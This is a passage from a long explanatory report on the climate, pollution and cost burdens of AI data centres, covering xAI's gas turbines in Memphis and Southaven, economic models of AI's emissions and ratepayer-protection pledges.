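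In August 2024 the county health department had no permits on file for the turbines. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines, but aerial photographs in April showed 35. The mayor said only 15 were running, but thermal images taken later that month showed more than 30 in use. In June the centre gave notice that it would sue on behalf of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, and xAI removed the turbines it had no permit for. The county approved the other 15 on 2 July. In December the local air pollution board dismissed an appeal as moot.

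By then xAI was doing much the same in Mississippi. On 16 July 2025 its affiliate MZX Tech bought a former power plant in Southaven to supply a second data centre, Colossus 2. That month the state regulator told xAI that its turbines needed no permit, because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) cites reporting, based on court filings, that xAI had 18 of these turbines running that summer and 57 by June 2026.

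xAI will use the trailers until it finishes a permanent gas plant on the site early in 2027, DeSoto County News reports, and in March 2026 the state approved 41 turbines for the plant. So xAI will have relied on "temporary" turbines in Southaven for about a year and a half, even if no single trailer stays for twelve months.

Most of the pollution figures are estimates of what xAI's turbines could emit, and they have risen as the company added more. The NAACP's complaint gave about 1,700 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, a main cause of smog, for at least 27 turbines. *DOJ Intervenes in xAI Gas Turbine Lawsuit, Citing National Security* (Bigica, 2026) gives 2,508 tons for 33. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reports an allegation of more than 5,000 tons, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. Actual emissions could be lower if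 some turbines stand idle.

Measurements are scarcer. A study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide rose by 3% after xAI came to Memphis, with peaks in late 2024, according to the centre's summary of a Time article. A rise that small could have other causes, and an average can hide days of heavy pollution in the nearest streets. The centre also published a study by Empower Analytics, which estimated the health damage from fine particles from the permanent Southaven plant at tens of millions of dollars. Angie Davis, whose daughter's family lives beside the plant, said in the Mississippi Free Press article *xAI Gas Turbines Causing Harm in Southaven, NAACP Argues* that "people have given up, it seems like".

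The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026, seeking pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). xAI replied that the turbines are "mobile sources", which need no such permit, and that it had relied on the regulator's advice. It also argued that the Constitution doesn't allow citizen groups to bring suits like this one. The plaintiffs answer that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is 100 feet long, according to Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*.

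xAI's other defence is urgency. In June it told the court that a sudden loss of power would cause its chatbot, Grok, to largely stop working (MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026)). The Justice Department asked to join the case and end it, with support from a Pentagon official who argued that without Colossus 2 xAI couldn't train better versions of Grok, as ESG Dive reports. He also wrote that the US military had used Grok in recent attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). In October xAI told an appeals court that the military "relies on Grok for targeting operations".

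The trial court refused the government's request on 19 October. On 30 October Judge Debra Brown ruled that the plant is not a mobile source and let the lawsuit go ahead. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI of its view, but held that the view didn't bind her. The NAACP hasn't yet won the controls or penalties it wants. The research firm Capstone had thought that a win for xAI could open a shortcut for off-grid fossil power across the country, according to Latitude Media's *Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power*.

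xAI may have saved only months by not getting permits first. Mississippi approved the permanent plant 55 days after xAI applied, and the Memphis permit took about six months. If xAI had applied in Southaven when it bought the site, it might have had a permit before the end of 2025, though opponents could have delayed it. A few months matter in this industry, but they are a much weaker excuse than the four to six years that developers usually cite. Since the regulator had said that no permit was necessary, xAI's decision at Southaven looks more like a legal gamble than open defiance.

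The lawsuit is about smog and does not directly address carbon emissions. If 495 megawatts of small turbines, the minimum the NAACP alleges, run at 80% of capacity, they would emit about 1.7 million tonnes of CO2 a year with or without a permit.

### How much gas, and the senators' letter

The IEA's April 2026 estimate of 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030 is probably the best guide to the total. If the fleet runs at half its capacity, since sites like these keep spare turbines, and emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would emit 26 to 47 million tonnes a year. That is 15% to 26% of what electricity for all data centres emits now. Gas plants that utilities build for data centres would add to this.

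Three Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse, Martin Heinrich and Chris Van Hollen, wrote to Altman on 13 March 2026 about OpenAI's share of the plans (Senate Environment and Public Works Committee, 2026). They listed four projects in New Mexico, Texas and Ohio, at 1.2, 1.2, 1.4 and 9.2 gigawatts. If all 13 gigawatts were gas and ran like the plant in the example, they would emit 36 million tonnes a year. That may be too high, because the senators' figures may be the size of the sites rather than of their gas plants. They give 1.2 gigawatts for Abilene, where Crusoe's first permit covered 360 megawatts.

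The senators asked why OpenAI had chosen gas over solar, wind, storage, geothermal or nuclear power, and whether it would capture any of the carbon. They also asked for the expected rate of return, and whether the projects would fail financially if OpenAI took steps to cut the pollution. The last question is the most useful, because if a project would still make money with carbon capture or solar panels, its owner is choosing gas for convenience or extra profit. The senators gave Altman two weeks to explain how his plans fit the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, or else "why you don't think that matters".

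They write that all the US gas projects in development would add 12.1 billion tons of CO2, double the country's annual emissions. That total includes plants for every kind of customer, not just data centres, and covers the plants' whole lifetimes. Spread over 30 years, it is about 400 million tons a year, or 7% of the country's annual emissions, which is still a lot for one group of new plants.

They also cite the Rocky Mountain Institute, a clean-energy think tank, which found that a methane leak of 0.2% makes gas as bad for the climate as coal. That holds only under assumptions that favour coal, such as counting the cooling effect of its sulphur pollution. On its own, a 0.2% leak adds about 6% to the warming from burning the gas over 20 years, but a 2% leak would add about 60%, so the senators were right to ask OpenAI where its gas comes from.

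### China's electricity and America's chips

OpenAI's figures on China are accurate but incomplete. China is adding power plants about eight times as fast as the United States, and Anthropic reports that Chinese construction permits typically take three to six months. Anthropic doesn't want to copy China's approach, and attributes some of the speed to laxer standards and to officials who skirt environmental reviews.

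But a country needs chips as well as power to train AI models, and the United States has been far ahead in chips. In May 2025 it hosted almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank. Carnegie adds that American projects move faster than those in most other countries, but it calls the lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are holding back American developers while China mobilises. Anthropic itself treats strict export controls on chips as crucial to keeping the lead, which implies that electricity alone won't decide the race.

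The comparison with China also gives little support for gas. Solar and wind made up more than four-fifths of the capacity China added in 2024, by its official statistics, and the source Anthropic cites for its own figure is a report on China's record year for both. Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid* points out that matching China would mean investing in electric technology, as China has done for two decades. Fear of the electron gap gives Americans good reason to want more power lines, panels and batteries quickly, but much less reason to want gas turbines that run for 25 years.

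The China argument also has a climate version. Coal will still supply much of the power for China's AI data centres, so a gas-powered data centre in Texas would cut emissions if it replaced one in China. That might happen if a customer could choose between the two. But in a race both countries build, so one data centre doesn't replace the other, and each country can cite the other's plans as a reason to build more.

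Fear of domestic rivals is easier to address than fear of China. If every American developer had to supply new clean power, none would fall behind another by doing so. Such a requirement would not bind Chinese companies, so the case against it has to rest on competition with China and on how much delay the rule would cause.

### Whether anything cleaner is as quick

Renewables and storage may be the quickest power to add, as David Turk told Congress, but most of those projects connect to the grid, so they wait in the same queue. A fair comparison with on-site turbines would use panels and batteries that are also built beside the data centre.

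A 1-gigawatt data centre running at 80% of capacity uses about 19 gigawatt-hours a day. By a rough calculation, generating that much on an average day in a sunny place would take 3.2 gigawatts of solar panels on something like 20,000 acres, with about 12 gigawatt-hours of batteries for the night. Cloudy weeks would require a good deal more. Few developers have that much land next to the site, and a company that wants no gas at all will probably have to wait longer than one that buys turbines.

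A mixture of gas and solar would be easier. With half as many panels and a few gigawatt-hours of batteries, the turbines would run about half as much, and the 70 million tonnes would fall to about 35 million. The developer could start on gas and add the panels over the next year or two without delaying the data centre's opening. Speed is therefore no reason to reject this plan, though cost might be. Anthropic writes that solar, batteries and geothermal "may prove the most economically efficient choices" for training sites over the next few years. But it also asks the government not to favour any one source and to speed up permits for gas.

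Data centres could also use less power when the grid is short of it. Utilities build for the few hours each year when demand peaks, such as very hot afternoons, and have capacity to spare the rest of the time. If its operator promises to cut use in those hours, a data centre can connect before the utility has finished every upgrade. Texas already lets new power plants connect on similar terms. In his letter, Lehane asks federal regulators to extend the idea and to speed up connections for large customers that can cut back. He says OpenAI's own data centres are designed to do so.

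The main obstacle is the price of the chips, since an owner who has spent billions on them wants to run them all the time. But shutting down completely for 100 hours a year would reduce a data centre's output by only about 1%. Running gas turbines for those hours instead would emit about 1 million tonnes over 25 years.

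## Attempts to calculate whether the benefit outweighs the climate damage

A company that burns gas to open a data centre sooner accepts some extra warming in return for faster AI development. Executives who defend this trade-off rarely quantify either side. Economists have begun to do so, and they mostly find that AI's economic gains exceed its climate damage. Their results depend on how much harm a tonne of CO2 does and how much growth AI will bring, and published estimates of each differ more than tenfold.

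### The price of a tonne

Economists estimate the damage from emissions in money using the social cost of carbon, the estimated worldwide damage from emitting one more tonne of CO2. The damage is spread over centuries, so they discount it, counting a loss in 2100 as smaller than the same loss today. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency put the figure at about $190 a tonne.

The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) *Power Hungry* (2025) uses a model of national economies that trade with one another to estimate the effects of AI's expected electricity demand. It projects that AI would add 1.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases by 2030 under current energy policies, or 1.3 billion under greener ones. Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025) reports that the IMF's economists valued this damage at $50.7 to $66.3 billion and called it "minor compared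 with the expected economic gains from AI". They priced the emissions at $39 a tonne, according to Modern Power Systems, and projected that AI would add half a percentage point to world growth each year.

*Code, carbon, kilowatts*, from the insurer Allianz, puts the climate damage from all data centres at $68 billion for 2025 alone, based on emissions of 286 million tonnes, including those from making the hardware. That is about $240 a tonne, far more than the IMF's figure. Allianz's total is slightly higher than the IMF's, although the IMF's estimate covers six times as many tonnes.

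The IMF's conclusion holds even at a much higher price per tonne of emissions. At $190 a tonne, the IMF's 1.7 billion tonnes would cost about $320 billion. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (Ye, Tol and Wang, 2026) gives a highest price of $599 for a tonne emitted in 2025, which would make the cost about $1 trillion. The world produces more than $100 trillion a year, so growing half a percentage point faster for six years would add over $10 trillion in total.

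The growth forecast is the weaker part of the sum. Ye and colleagues list an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by only 0.5 to 0.7% over a whole decade. Gains on that scale would come to a little over $1 trillion in six years, roughly the same as the damage at $599 a tonne. (If AI paid off so poorly, companies would presumably build fewer data centres, and the damage would shrink too.)

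In *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, Muller (2026) traced the electricity used by about 2,800 American data centres to their local grids, then valued both the greenhouse gases and the early deaths from air pollution (Fortune, 2026). He estimates the damage at about $25 billion for 2025, within a range of $10 to $33 billion. The data centres used about 250 TWh, so the damage is about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, more than the roughly eight cents American industry paid for power in 2024. It is also about 5% of the data centre industry's contribution to GDP, and in some states it exceeds that contribution. Muller agrees with the IMF that AI's share of the damage is small beside its potential productivity gains, although most of those gains are forecasts and the damage has already happened.

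### How DICE links the economy to the climate

Many estimates of the social cost of carbon come from integrated assessment models, which join a model of the economy to a model of the climate. The best known is DICE, which the American economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s and which helped win him a Nobel prize in 2018. DICE treats the world as one economy and moves forward in steps of five years. Each step works like this:

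1. Capital, labour and technology produce the world's output.
2. Producing it causes emissions, apart from the share that society pays to avoid.
3. Emissions build up in the air and raise the temperature.
4. The higher temperature destroys a fraction of output.
5. Society divides the rest between consumption, new investment and cutting emissions, which sets the starting point for the next step.

A computer searches for the path that gives people the most welfare over time, with later welfare discounted. Researchers can also fix climate policy at a weak level and calculate the results. To find the social cost of carbon, they add one tonne of emissions in a chosen year, run the model again and add up the lost consumption.

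In the 2023 version, the percentage of output lost is 0.3467 multiplied by the square of the warming in degrees Celsius. The loss is 1.4% at 2°C, 3.1% at 3°C and 7% at 4.5°C. Between 2.7°C and 2.8°C, the loss therefore grows by about 0.19% of output, nearly twice the 0.10% increase between 1.4°C and 1.5°C.

### Putting AI into the model

In August 2026 Ye, Tol and Wang published a version of DICE that includes an AI sector with its own equipment and workers. In the model, AI speeds up technical progress and lets machines do more of the work, so the economy grows faster. The AI sector emits more per dollar of equipment than other industries, but AI also cuts emissions elsewhere and helps people adapt to warming, for instance through better flood forecasts.

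One analysis compares two scenarios. In the first, AI resembles earlier information and communications technology, and income per person ends up growing by about 2.1% a year, compared with 1.8% in 2100 without AI. In the second, AI sets off a new industrial revolution and growth reaches 4.1%. The first scenario is based on published forecasts, and the second on three past industrial revolutions, each of which more than doubled the growth rate.

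One calculation starts with AI-sector emissions of 220 million tonnes in 2020, a figure chosen from published estimates for data centres that range from 38 to 330 million tonnes. It assumes that AI's applications will save 3 billion tonnes in 2035, between the IEA's estimate and that of Stern and his co-authors.

| | No AI | ICT-like AI | Industrial-revolution AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions in 2100, weak policy (billion tonnes) | 61.8 | 76.2 | 111.1 |
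| Warming in 2100, weak policy | 3.4°C | 3.5°C | 4.2°C |
| Gain from AI before its climate costs (% of consumption) | | 7.6 | 87.2 |
| Share of the gain lost, weak policy | | 21% | 27% |
| Share of the gain lost, best carbon tax | | 3.6% | 1.1% |
| Share of the gain lost, warming held below 2°C | | 10.6% | 3.0% |

A gain of 7.6% means that AI is worth as much to people as a 7.6% rise in their consumption every year from now on. Weak policy means an average world carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne in 2020 and rises 2.5% a year.

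These results contradict the claim that AI will solve climate change, because AI adds 0.1°C of warming by 2100 in one scenario and 0.8°C in the other. In the ICT scenario, AI's applications save about 8 billion tonnes a year by 2100, but its computing adds 9.9 billion and the larger economy it creates adds another 12.8 billion. Executives who say AI will offset its emissions usually leave out the emissions from economic growth, which are the largest of the three quantities. Yet AI still makes people better off in both scenarios, even under weak policy. The study therefore gives some support to executives who accept the climate harm in exchange for growth, but none to those who promise that AI will cut emissions overall.

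Ye and colleagues also find that climate policy and AI investment support each other. Under weak policy, the best share of world output to invest in AI in 2100 is 3.3% in the ICT scenario and 5.1% in the other. With warming held below 2°C, those shares rise to 3.7% and 12.7%. Preventing warming raises the return on AI because warming destroys part of what AI would help to produce.

This is a good answer to the view that the world must choose between AI and the climate, but it is less useful to a company deciding whether to wait for clean power. DICE has a single planner who gains from all the damage avoided, whereas a company that pays to cut its emissions shares the benefit with eight billion other people. The model also leaves out competition between companies, the race with China and the queue for grid connections.

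### What the two results depend on

The finding that AI adds to emissions depends largely on the limit assumed for how much it can save. In the central case, AI's applications can never remove more than 10% of the world's emissions, however capable AI becomes. The applications would have to remove about 28% in the ICT scenario and 90% in the other to cancel out the emissions AI adds. Ye and colleagues tested other limits, but only up to 20%.

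A limit of 10% is reasonable for existing applications, and generous compared with any measured effect. But the study also leaves AI out of the part of the DICE model that sets the cost of cutting emissions, so AI never makes clean power cheaper. Demis Hassabis expects AI to do that through new materials and fusion. The study is therefore strong evidence against the claim that route planning and smarter factories will outweigh AI's emissions, but it doesn't test whether the breakthroughs Hassabis expects would do so.

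Other choices probably overstate the harm. The starting figure of 220 million tonnes covers all data centres, although AI was a small part of their work in 2020. By 2100, computing in the ICT scenario emits about 55 times as much as electricity for all data centres does today, which is possible only if power for AI is still far from clean by then. The assumed warming without AI is also higher than the 2.8°C that UNEP expects from current policies, and each tonne does more harm in a hotter world.

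The net gain from AI rests mostly on the damage formula. Ye and colleagues tried two alternatives from a review of published damage estimates:

| Share of AI's gain lost to climate costs | ICT-like AI | Industrial-revolution AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DICE damage, weak policy | 21% | 27% |
| Lower damage estimate, weak policy | 5% | 25% |
| Higher damage estimate, weak policy | 106% | 45% |
| Higher damage estimate, best carbon tax | 8% | 4% |

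With the higher estimate of climate damage and weak climate policy, AI with benefits similar to those of ICT leaves the world slightly worse off than it would be without AI. With the same estimate and a well-set carbon tax, the world loses only 8% of the gain from AI. So if warming turns out to be very harmful and AI only moderately useful, whether AI is worth having depends on climate policy.

Some estimates of climate damage are higher still. Wim Vanderbauwhede, a computer scientist who studies the emissions of computing, cites a British actuaries' report that he says predicts a 50% fall in GDP at 2.5°C of warming, whereas DICE puts the loss at about 2% of output. Economists and actuaries whose estimates differ by a factor of more than twenty are unlikely to agree on whether AI is worth its emissions.

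The discount rate matters less. With the lower rate from Stern's 2006 review, the climate costs cancel 32% of the gain in the ICT scenario and 45% in the other.

The last important choice favours AI. Ye and colleagues assume that AI can remove up to 42% of climate damage by helping people adapt, with half of that effect arriving by 2050. They reached 42% by assuming that AI could prevent half the losses in fields such as farming and health, and they acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports such estimates. Without this adaptation benefit, the loss in the ICT scenario rises from 21% to 36% of AI's gain.

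### Emissions if the industry gets the growth it wants

Ye and colleagues derive AI's emissions from economic growth, whereas Vanderbauwhede's article *The growth the AI industry wants is disastrous for climate change* starts from projections of data-centre growth. The article summarises a paper he presented in Lancaster in September 2026. He combined the world's average emissions per unit of electricity, which he says are falling by about 2.5% a year, with the emissions from making servers and buildings.

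He applied this method to the IEA's scenarios, in which data centres use about 750 to 1,750 TWh in 2035, and found that emissions rise from around 150 million tonnes in 2020 to between 350 and 1,250 million in 2035. The top of that range is two and a half times the IEA's faster-growth projection, probably largely because he counts manufacturing.

He also used growth scenarios from the consultancy McKinsey. In his worst case, AI data centres alone would use up the world's CO2 budget by 2040, and manufacturing would emit about as much as electricity.

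The 1.5°C pathways of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, cut CO2 emissions by about 80% between 2019 and 2040, leaving a budget of roughly 8 billion tonnes for that year. Suppose half of this came from electricity used by AI data centres, and grid emissions had fallen by 2.5% a year to about 0.3 tonnes per megawatt-hour. By a rough calculation, the data centres would then need about 13,000 TWh, nearly half of all the electricity the world used in 2025. To reach that level from what all data centres used in 2025, demand would have to grow by 25% a year for 15 years, compared with 17% growth in 2025.

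That growth isn't impossible. A University of Cambridge report projects that the tech industry's energy demand could be five to 25 times higher by 2040. But the growth would have to continue long after the IEA expects shortages of chips and equipment to slow it, and customers would have to pay for all that computing. The worst case also combines a strict carbon budget with grids that become cleaner slowly. If governments were following a 1.5°C path, they would have cleaned up the grids much faster.

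Vanderbauwhede's assumption that owners replace servers every three years is also questionable. He calls it conservative because he thinks they replace AI servers after 18 to 24 months, but rising cloud prices for Nvidia's six-year-old chips suggest that owners keep them running much longer. Longer lives would mean fewer new servers and lower manufacturing emissions.

His worst case is best read as an estimate of emissions if the industry grows as much as it hopes to. If demand falls short, most of these emissions will not occur. But he argues that the expectation of growth is itself harmful, because power companies keep old fossil plants open and build new ones to prepare for it.

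A count of actual data centres gives a far lower figure for this decade. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) uses public records on 9,946 data centres, identifies those built for AI and adds documented expansion plans. It estimates that AI data centres emitted 20.4 million tonnes in 2024 and will emit 68.7 million in 2030 under current policies. Ye and colleagues' starting figure for the AI sector, 220 million tonnes in 2020, is more than ten times the 2024 estimate.

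The count is probably too low, because it leaves out manufacturing and any AI centre that can't be identified from public evidence. It still gives a much better picture of the next few years than a growth curve does. Xie and colleagues also find that the 2030 figure would fall to 48.3 million tonnes if grids were on course for net zero by 2050. In that case, the extra emissions from on-site fossil power in the United States would exceed those of all AI data centres outside the country.

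### One company's bill

The social cost of carbon can also be used to estimate the damage from a single company's emissions. Suppose a company emits 20 million tonnes a year, about what Microsoft reports, and spends $190 billion a year building data centres. At $190 a tonne, its annual emissions do $3.8 billion of damage, or 2% of that spending. With location-based emissions, which for Microsoft are about 30 million tonnes, the damage is $5.7 billion.

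| Price per tonne | Damage from 20 million tonnes | Share of building budget | Damage from 30 million tonnes | Share of building budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $39 (IMF) | $0.8 billion | 0.4% | $1.2 billion | 0.6% |
| $190 (US government, 2023) | $3.8 billion | 2.0% | $5.7 billion | 3.0% |
| $240 (implied by Allianz) | $4.8 billion | 2.5% | $7.2 billion | 3.8% |
| $599 (Ye and colleagues, higher damage) | $12.0 billion | 6.3% | $18.0 billion | 9.5% |

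The last row uses their 2025 price from the ICT scenario with the best carbon tax. Their standard damage formula gives $53 there, and the lower one gives $29.

Even the largest damage figure is under a tenth of the building budget, so an executive could fairly say that the damage is small compared with the investment. But that budget is a cost, and the benefit is whatever customers and shareholders gain beyond it, which may be nothing if the investment fails.

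The calculation also compares one year of emissions with the cost of equipment that will run for several years. Stargate's $500 billion covers 10 gigawatts, or about $50 billion per gigawatt. A gigawatt of on-site gas power running at 80% of capacity emits about 14 million tonnes over five years, a plausible life for the chips. At $190 a tonne, those emissions cause $2.7 billion of damage, about 5% of the cost of the site. At $599 a tonne, the damage is 17% of the cost.

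A company could pay a bill of 2% or 5% and keep building, but the bill might well change where it buys its power. At $190 a tonne, gas power that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour would cost an extra $76 per megawatt-hour. That would roughly double what American industry pays for electricity and make solar panels with batteries much more attractive. The small bill is therefore a good reason to let data centres go ahead, but a poor reason to power them with gas, since a company that can easily pay for the damage can probably afford to avoid much of it.

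Allianz finds that the same computing can cause up to 24 times more emissions on one country's grid than on another's. Moving work between existing data centres helps much less. *Modelling Scenarios for Carbon-aware Geographic Load Shifting of Compute Workloads* (Vanderbauwhede, 2025) estimates a realistic saving of around 5%, even without accounting for the limits of the grids that would receive the work.

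The social cost of carbon measures the harm from one extra tonne, so it becomes unreliable for very large changes in emissions. Ye and colleagues avoid it for that reason when they compare whole futures with and without AI. The measure works well enough for Microsoft's 20 million tonnes, but not for a scenario in which AI uses up the world's carbon budget.

### What the sums leave out

Carbon emissions are only part of the harm. MIT Sloan reports that John Sterman and Turliuk, MIT researchers who study AI's climate effects, list issues their climate analysis excludes, including rising electricity prices, water use, air pollution, demand for critical metals, security, privacy and social justice. The climate calculations by the IMF, Allianz, and Ye and colleagues leave out smog from gas turbines. Muller includes local pollution and finds that Texas and Virginia bear 30% of the national damage.

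DICE also represents irreversible harm poorly. Its damage depends on the temperature at the time, so if the world cooled again, the damage would disappear in the model, even though an extinct species or a melted ice sheet would not come back. The estimated cost of such losses is also low. In the breakdown that Ye and colleagues use for 3°C of warming, damage to ecosystems costs 0.23% of GDP and catastrophes cost 0.24%, while changes in how people spend their time count as a benefit worth 0.33%.

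The models also add together everyone's gains and losses. DICE treats the whole world as one representative household, so a profit in California can cancel out a lost harvest in Mozambique, even though the farmer gets none of the profit. A net gain means only that the winners could in principle compensate the losers and still be better off.

Even if AI as a whole is worth its emissions, some uses of it may not be. Rottenberg and colleagues recommend weighing each application's environmental, social and economic effects together, and they accept that digital entertainment, for example, could be worth its environmental cost. Nobody can weigh billions of requests a day by hand. A carbon price would partly solve this, because customers would have to value an answer or a video enough to pay for the climate damage from producing it.

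The best results in Ye and colleagues' study depend on a worldwide carbon tax, which for the most part nobody charges. In those results, climate costs take only 1% to 4% of AI's gains. Under the weak policy, which is closer to current policy, AI companies and their customers keep most of the gains, and people who may never use AI bear much of the damage.

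## Who bears the cost and whether they have agreed to it

The people who bear the damage may not have agreed to it, even if the world gains overall. In 2026 tech executives began to treat public agreement as a separate problem. They were mostly thinking of Americans worried about power bills and water, and much of the argument was no longer about carbon.

### Social permission

Satya Nadella raised the subject of public permission in Davos on 20 January, in a public conversation with Laurence Fink, chief executive of BlackRock, an investment firm that invests in AI infrastructure alongside Microsoft. According to the transcript in dig.watch's *Conversation with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft* (2026), he said that unless people use AI for something that changes outcomes, "we will quickly lose even the social permission" to take energy, "which is a scarce resource", and turn it into tokens.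 The outcomes he listed were better health and education, more efficient public services, and more competitive companies of every size. PC Gamer's *Microsoft CEO warns that we must 'do something useful' with AI* (2026) reports almost the same words. The dig.watch summary puts a tidier version in quotation marks, but it appears to be a paraphrase.

Nadella's condition concerns what AI achieves and sets no limit on the damage. Read literally, it would let an industry that cured diseases keep its permission even if it ran on coal. He also didn't say who grants the permission, or how anyone would know that the industry had lost it. Permission ordinarily comes from a particular person who can refuse beforehand. He described something closer to public tolerance, which a company may discover it has lost only after it has built a data centre. On his terms, a benefit to hospital patients in one country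 could justify a gas turbine beside somebody's house in another.

By August, Sam Altman thought much of the public tolerance for data centres had gone. "Clearly, people hate data centers—right now, at least," he told Time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Clearly, people hate data centers*). He remembered every city wanting OpenAI's data centres a few years earlier, according to ThePrint's *Sam Altman totally gets it* (2026). He thought the company could solve the problem by building where fewer people live.

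Remote sites would spare many people the noise and exhaust and leave more room for solar panels. But they would not change the carbon emissions or the effect on the bills of everyone who shares the grid. The remaining nuisance would fall on fewer people, who have fewer votes. Altman conceded that people are hostile, but not that they are right. In February he had called the best-known claim about ChatGPT's water use "totally insane". OpenAI did not plan to build less, either. Sachin Katti, who oversees its computing, told Time that "we should have bought a lot more".

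### Microsoft's Community-First plan

Microsoft had made a more specific offer a week before Davos. Donald Trump had just written on social media that the big technology companies must "pay their own way", Latitude Media reports. On 13 January Brad Smith set out five commitments in Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026):

- pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, including new grid equipment
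- use less water, and return more than it withdraws to the same water districts
- train local people for construction and technical jobs
- pay full local property taxes instead of asking for a reduction
- fund AI training and local charities

Smith rejected the idea that AI is so beneficial that the public should help pay for its electricity. He wrote that asking the public to do this when tech companies are so profitable would be "both unfair and politically unrealistic". He also attributed part of the recent rise in bills to several years of inflation, supply problems and overdue grid repairs.

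The water commitments are more detailed than most. Microsoft will publish its water use for each US data-centre region, and its newest design, already in use in Wisconsin and Georgia, needs no drinking water for cooling. It aims to improve water use per unit of computing by 40% by 2030, which it could do even if its total use rises. According to Smith and Nakagawa, Microsoft returned more water worldwide than it withdrew for the first time in the year to June 2025. Restoring a wetland in the Midwest does not help a dry town in Arizona, though, and they concede that a global total is not enough.

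The commitments cover data centres that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, so on a strict reading they leave out buildings it rents from other companies. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026), it was unclear how the company would keep them. The electricity promise becomes binding only when a state regulator writes it into a tariff, the official schedule of prices that a utility may charge. Microsoft supports one in Wisconsin that would make "Very Large Customers" pay the full cost of the power they need. None of the five commitments concerns carbon, which Microsoft covers in a separate 2030 pledge.

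### The White House pledge

On 4 March seven technology companies accepted the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. Nilsen, reporting for CNN, saw the event as another attempt to calm voters' worries about affordability before the midterm elections. The companies promised to "build, bring, or buy" enough new power for their data centres and to pay for the grid upgrades these require. They also agreed to negotiate separate rates and pay them whether or not they use the electricity, according to the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge Proclamation* (2026). *White House and Leading AI Companies Commit to Ratepayer Protection*, an analysis by the law firm Perkins Coie, also lists promises to hire and train local people and to lend backup generators to the grid in emergencies.

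Take-or-pay contracts, which require customers to pay regardless of use, matter because grid equipment can outlast the business it was built to serve. Suppose a utility spends $600 million on lines and substations for one data centre and plans to recover $30 million a year, before interest, for 20 years. If the data centre closes after five years, $450 million remains unpaid, or $1,500 for each of the utility's 300,000 other customers. Under a 20-year take-or-pay contract, the data centre's owner would still owe that money.

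Even if every signatory keeps the pledge, some costs will reach households. Perkins Coie points out that the pledge doesn't address competition for natural gas, copper and turbines. A data centre that pays for all the wires serving it can still raise the price of gas for power plants that supply other customers.

The pledge is voluntary and isn't written into law, so the main penalties for breaking it are bad publicity and political trouble. It also doesn't define what counts as new power, and Perkins Coie thinks restarted reactors, projects already under construction and new gas plants could all arguably qualify.

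The White House added nearly 200 signatories to its ratepayer protection pledge on 23 July, according to *Trump expands ratepayer protection pledge* (Merino, 2026). *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers* (Moon, 2026) still describes the pledge as non-binding. One new signatory was the utility Duke Energy. *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge* (McLaughlin, 2026) reports that North Carolina's governor, Josh Stein, and attorney general, Jeff Jackson, want Duke to turn the promise into protections the state can enforce. A proposal from one Duke subsidiary could raise its customers' rates by 18%.

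Legislators have begun to do something similar. In September the House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would make data centres that need 100 megawatts or more pay for the upgrades they cause. The Center for Data Innovation's *Ratepayer Protection Act Should Apply to All Large Electricity Users* (2026) supports the principle but objects to singling out data centres, and a new wire does cost the same whether it serves a data centre or a steelworks. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners doubted that the Senate would pass the bill before the midterms, and thought it would mostly reinforce the states' existing move towards special tariffs for large users (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

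### Schmidt's answer

Two days after the signing, Schmidt (2026), in *Big tech should power its own AI ambitions*, called the pledge a good start but argued that companies should go further and build data centres beside their own power sources, so that households never pay for AI. He reasoned that staying off the grid avoids the cost of upgrading it, while paying for upgrades covers that cost only for a while. Any spare power could later flow to the grid and lower bills. He warned that if people believe a technology "is being built on their backs", the backlash is hard to reverse.

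Fortune's byline identifies Schmidt as co-founder and chairman of Bolt but doesn't mention that Bolt develops data-centre sites with their own power. He was recommending what his company sells. He may still be right about bills, but readers should have been told.

He doesn't specify a fuel or mention emissions. In the United States the quickest way to follow his advice is to install gas turbines, and a site that keeps its neighbours' bills down may still pollute their air, as xAI's did in Memphis. Nadella had been sceptical of the idea in January, when he told Fink that private power plants were possible in the United States but "not long-term scalable", and that data centres belonged on the grid with the rest of the economy.

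| Proposal | What it covers | What could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Community-First plan | Power costs, water, jobs, property tax and training near the data centres it builds, owns and operates | Public pressure, and state regulators for the power costs |
| White House pledge | New power supply, grid upgrades, separate rates, local jobs and emergency power | Public and political pressure, and state regulators for the rates |
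| Schmidt's article | Household bills, by keeping data centres off the shared grid | Nothing, since it is advice |
| Ratepayer Protection Act | Grid upgrades for data centres of 100 megawatts or more | Federal law, if the Senate passes it |

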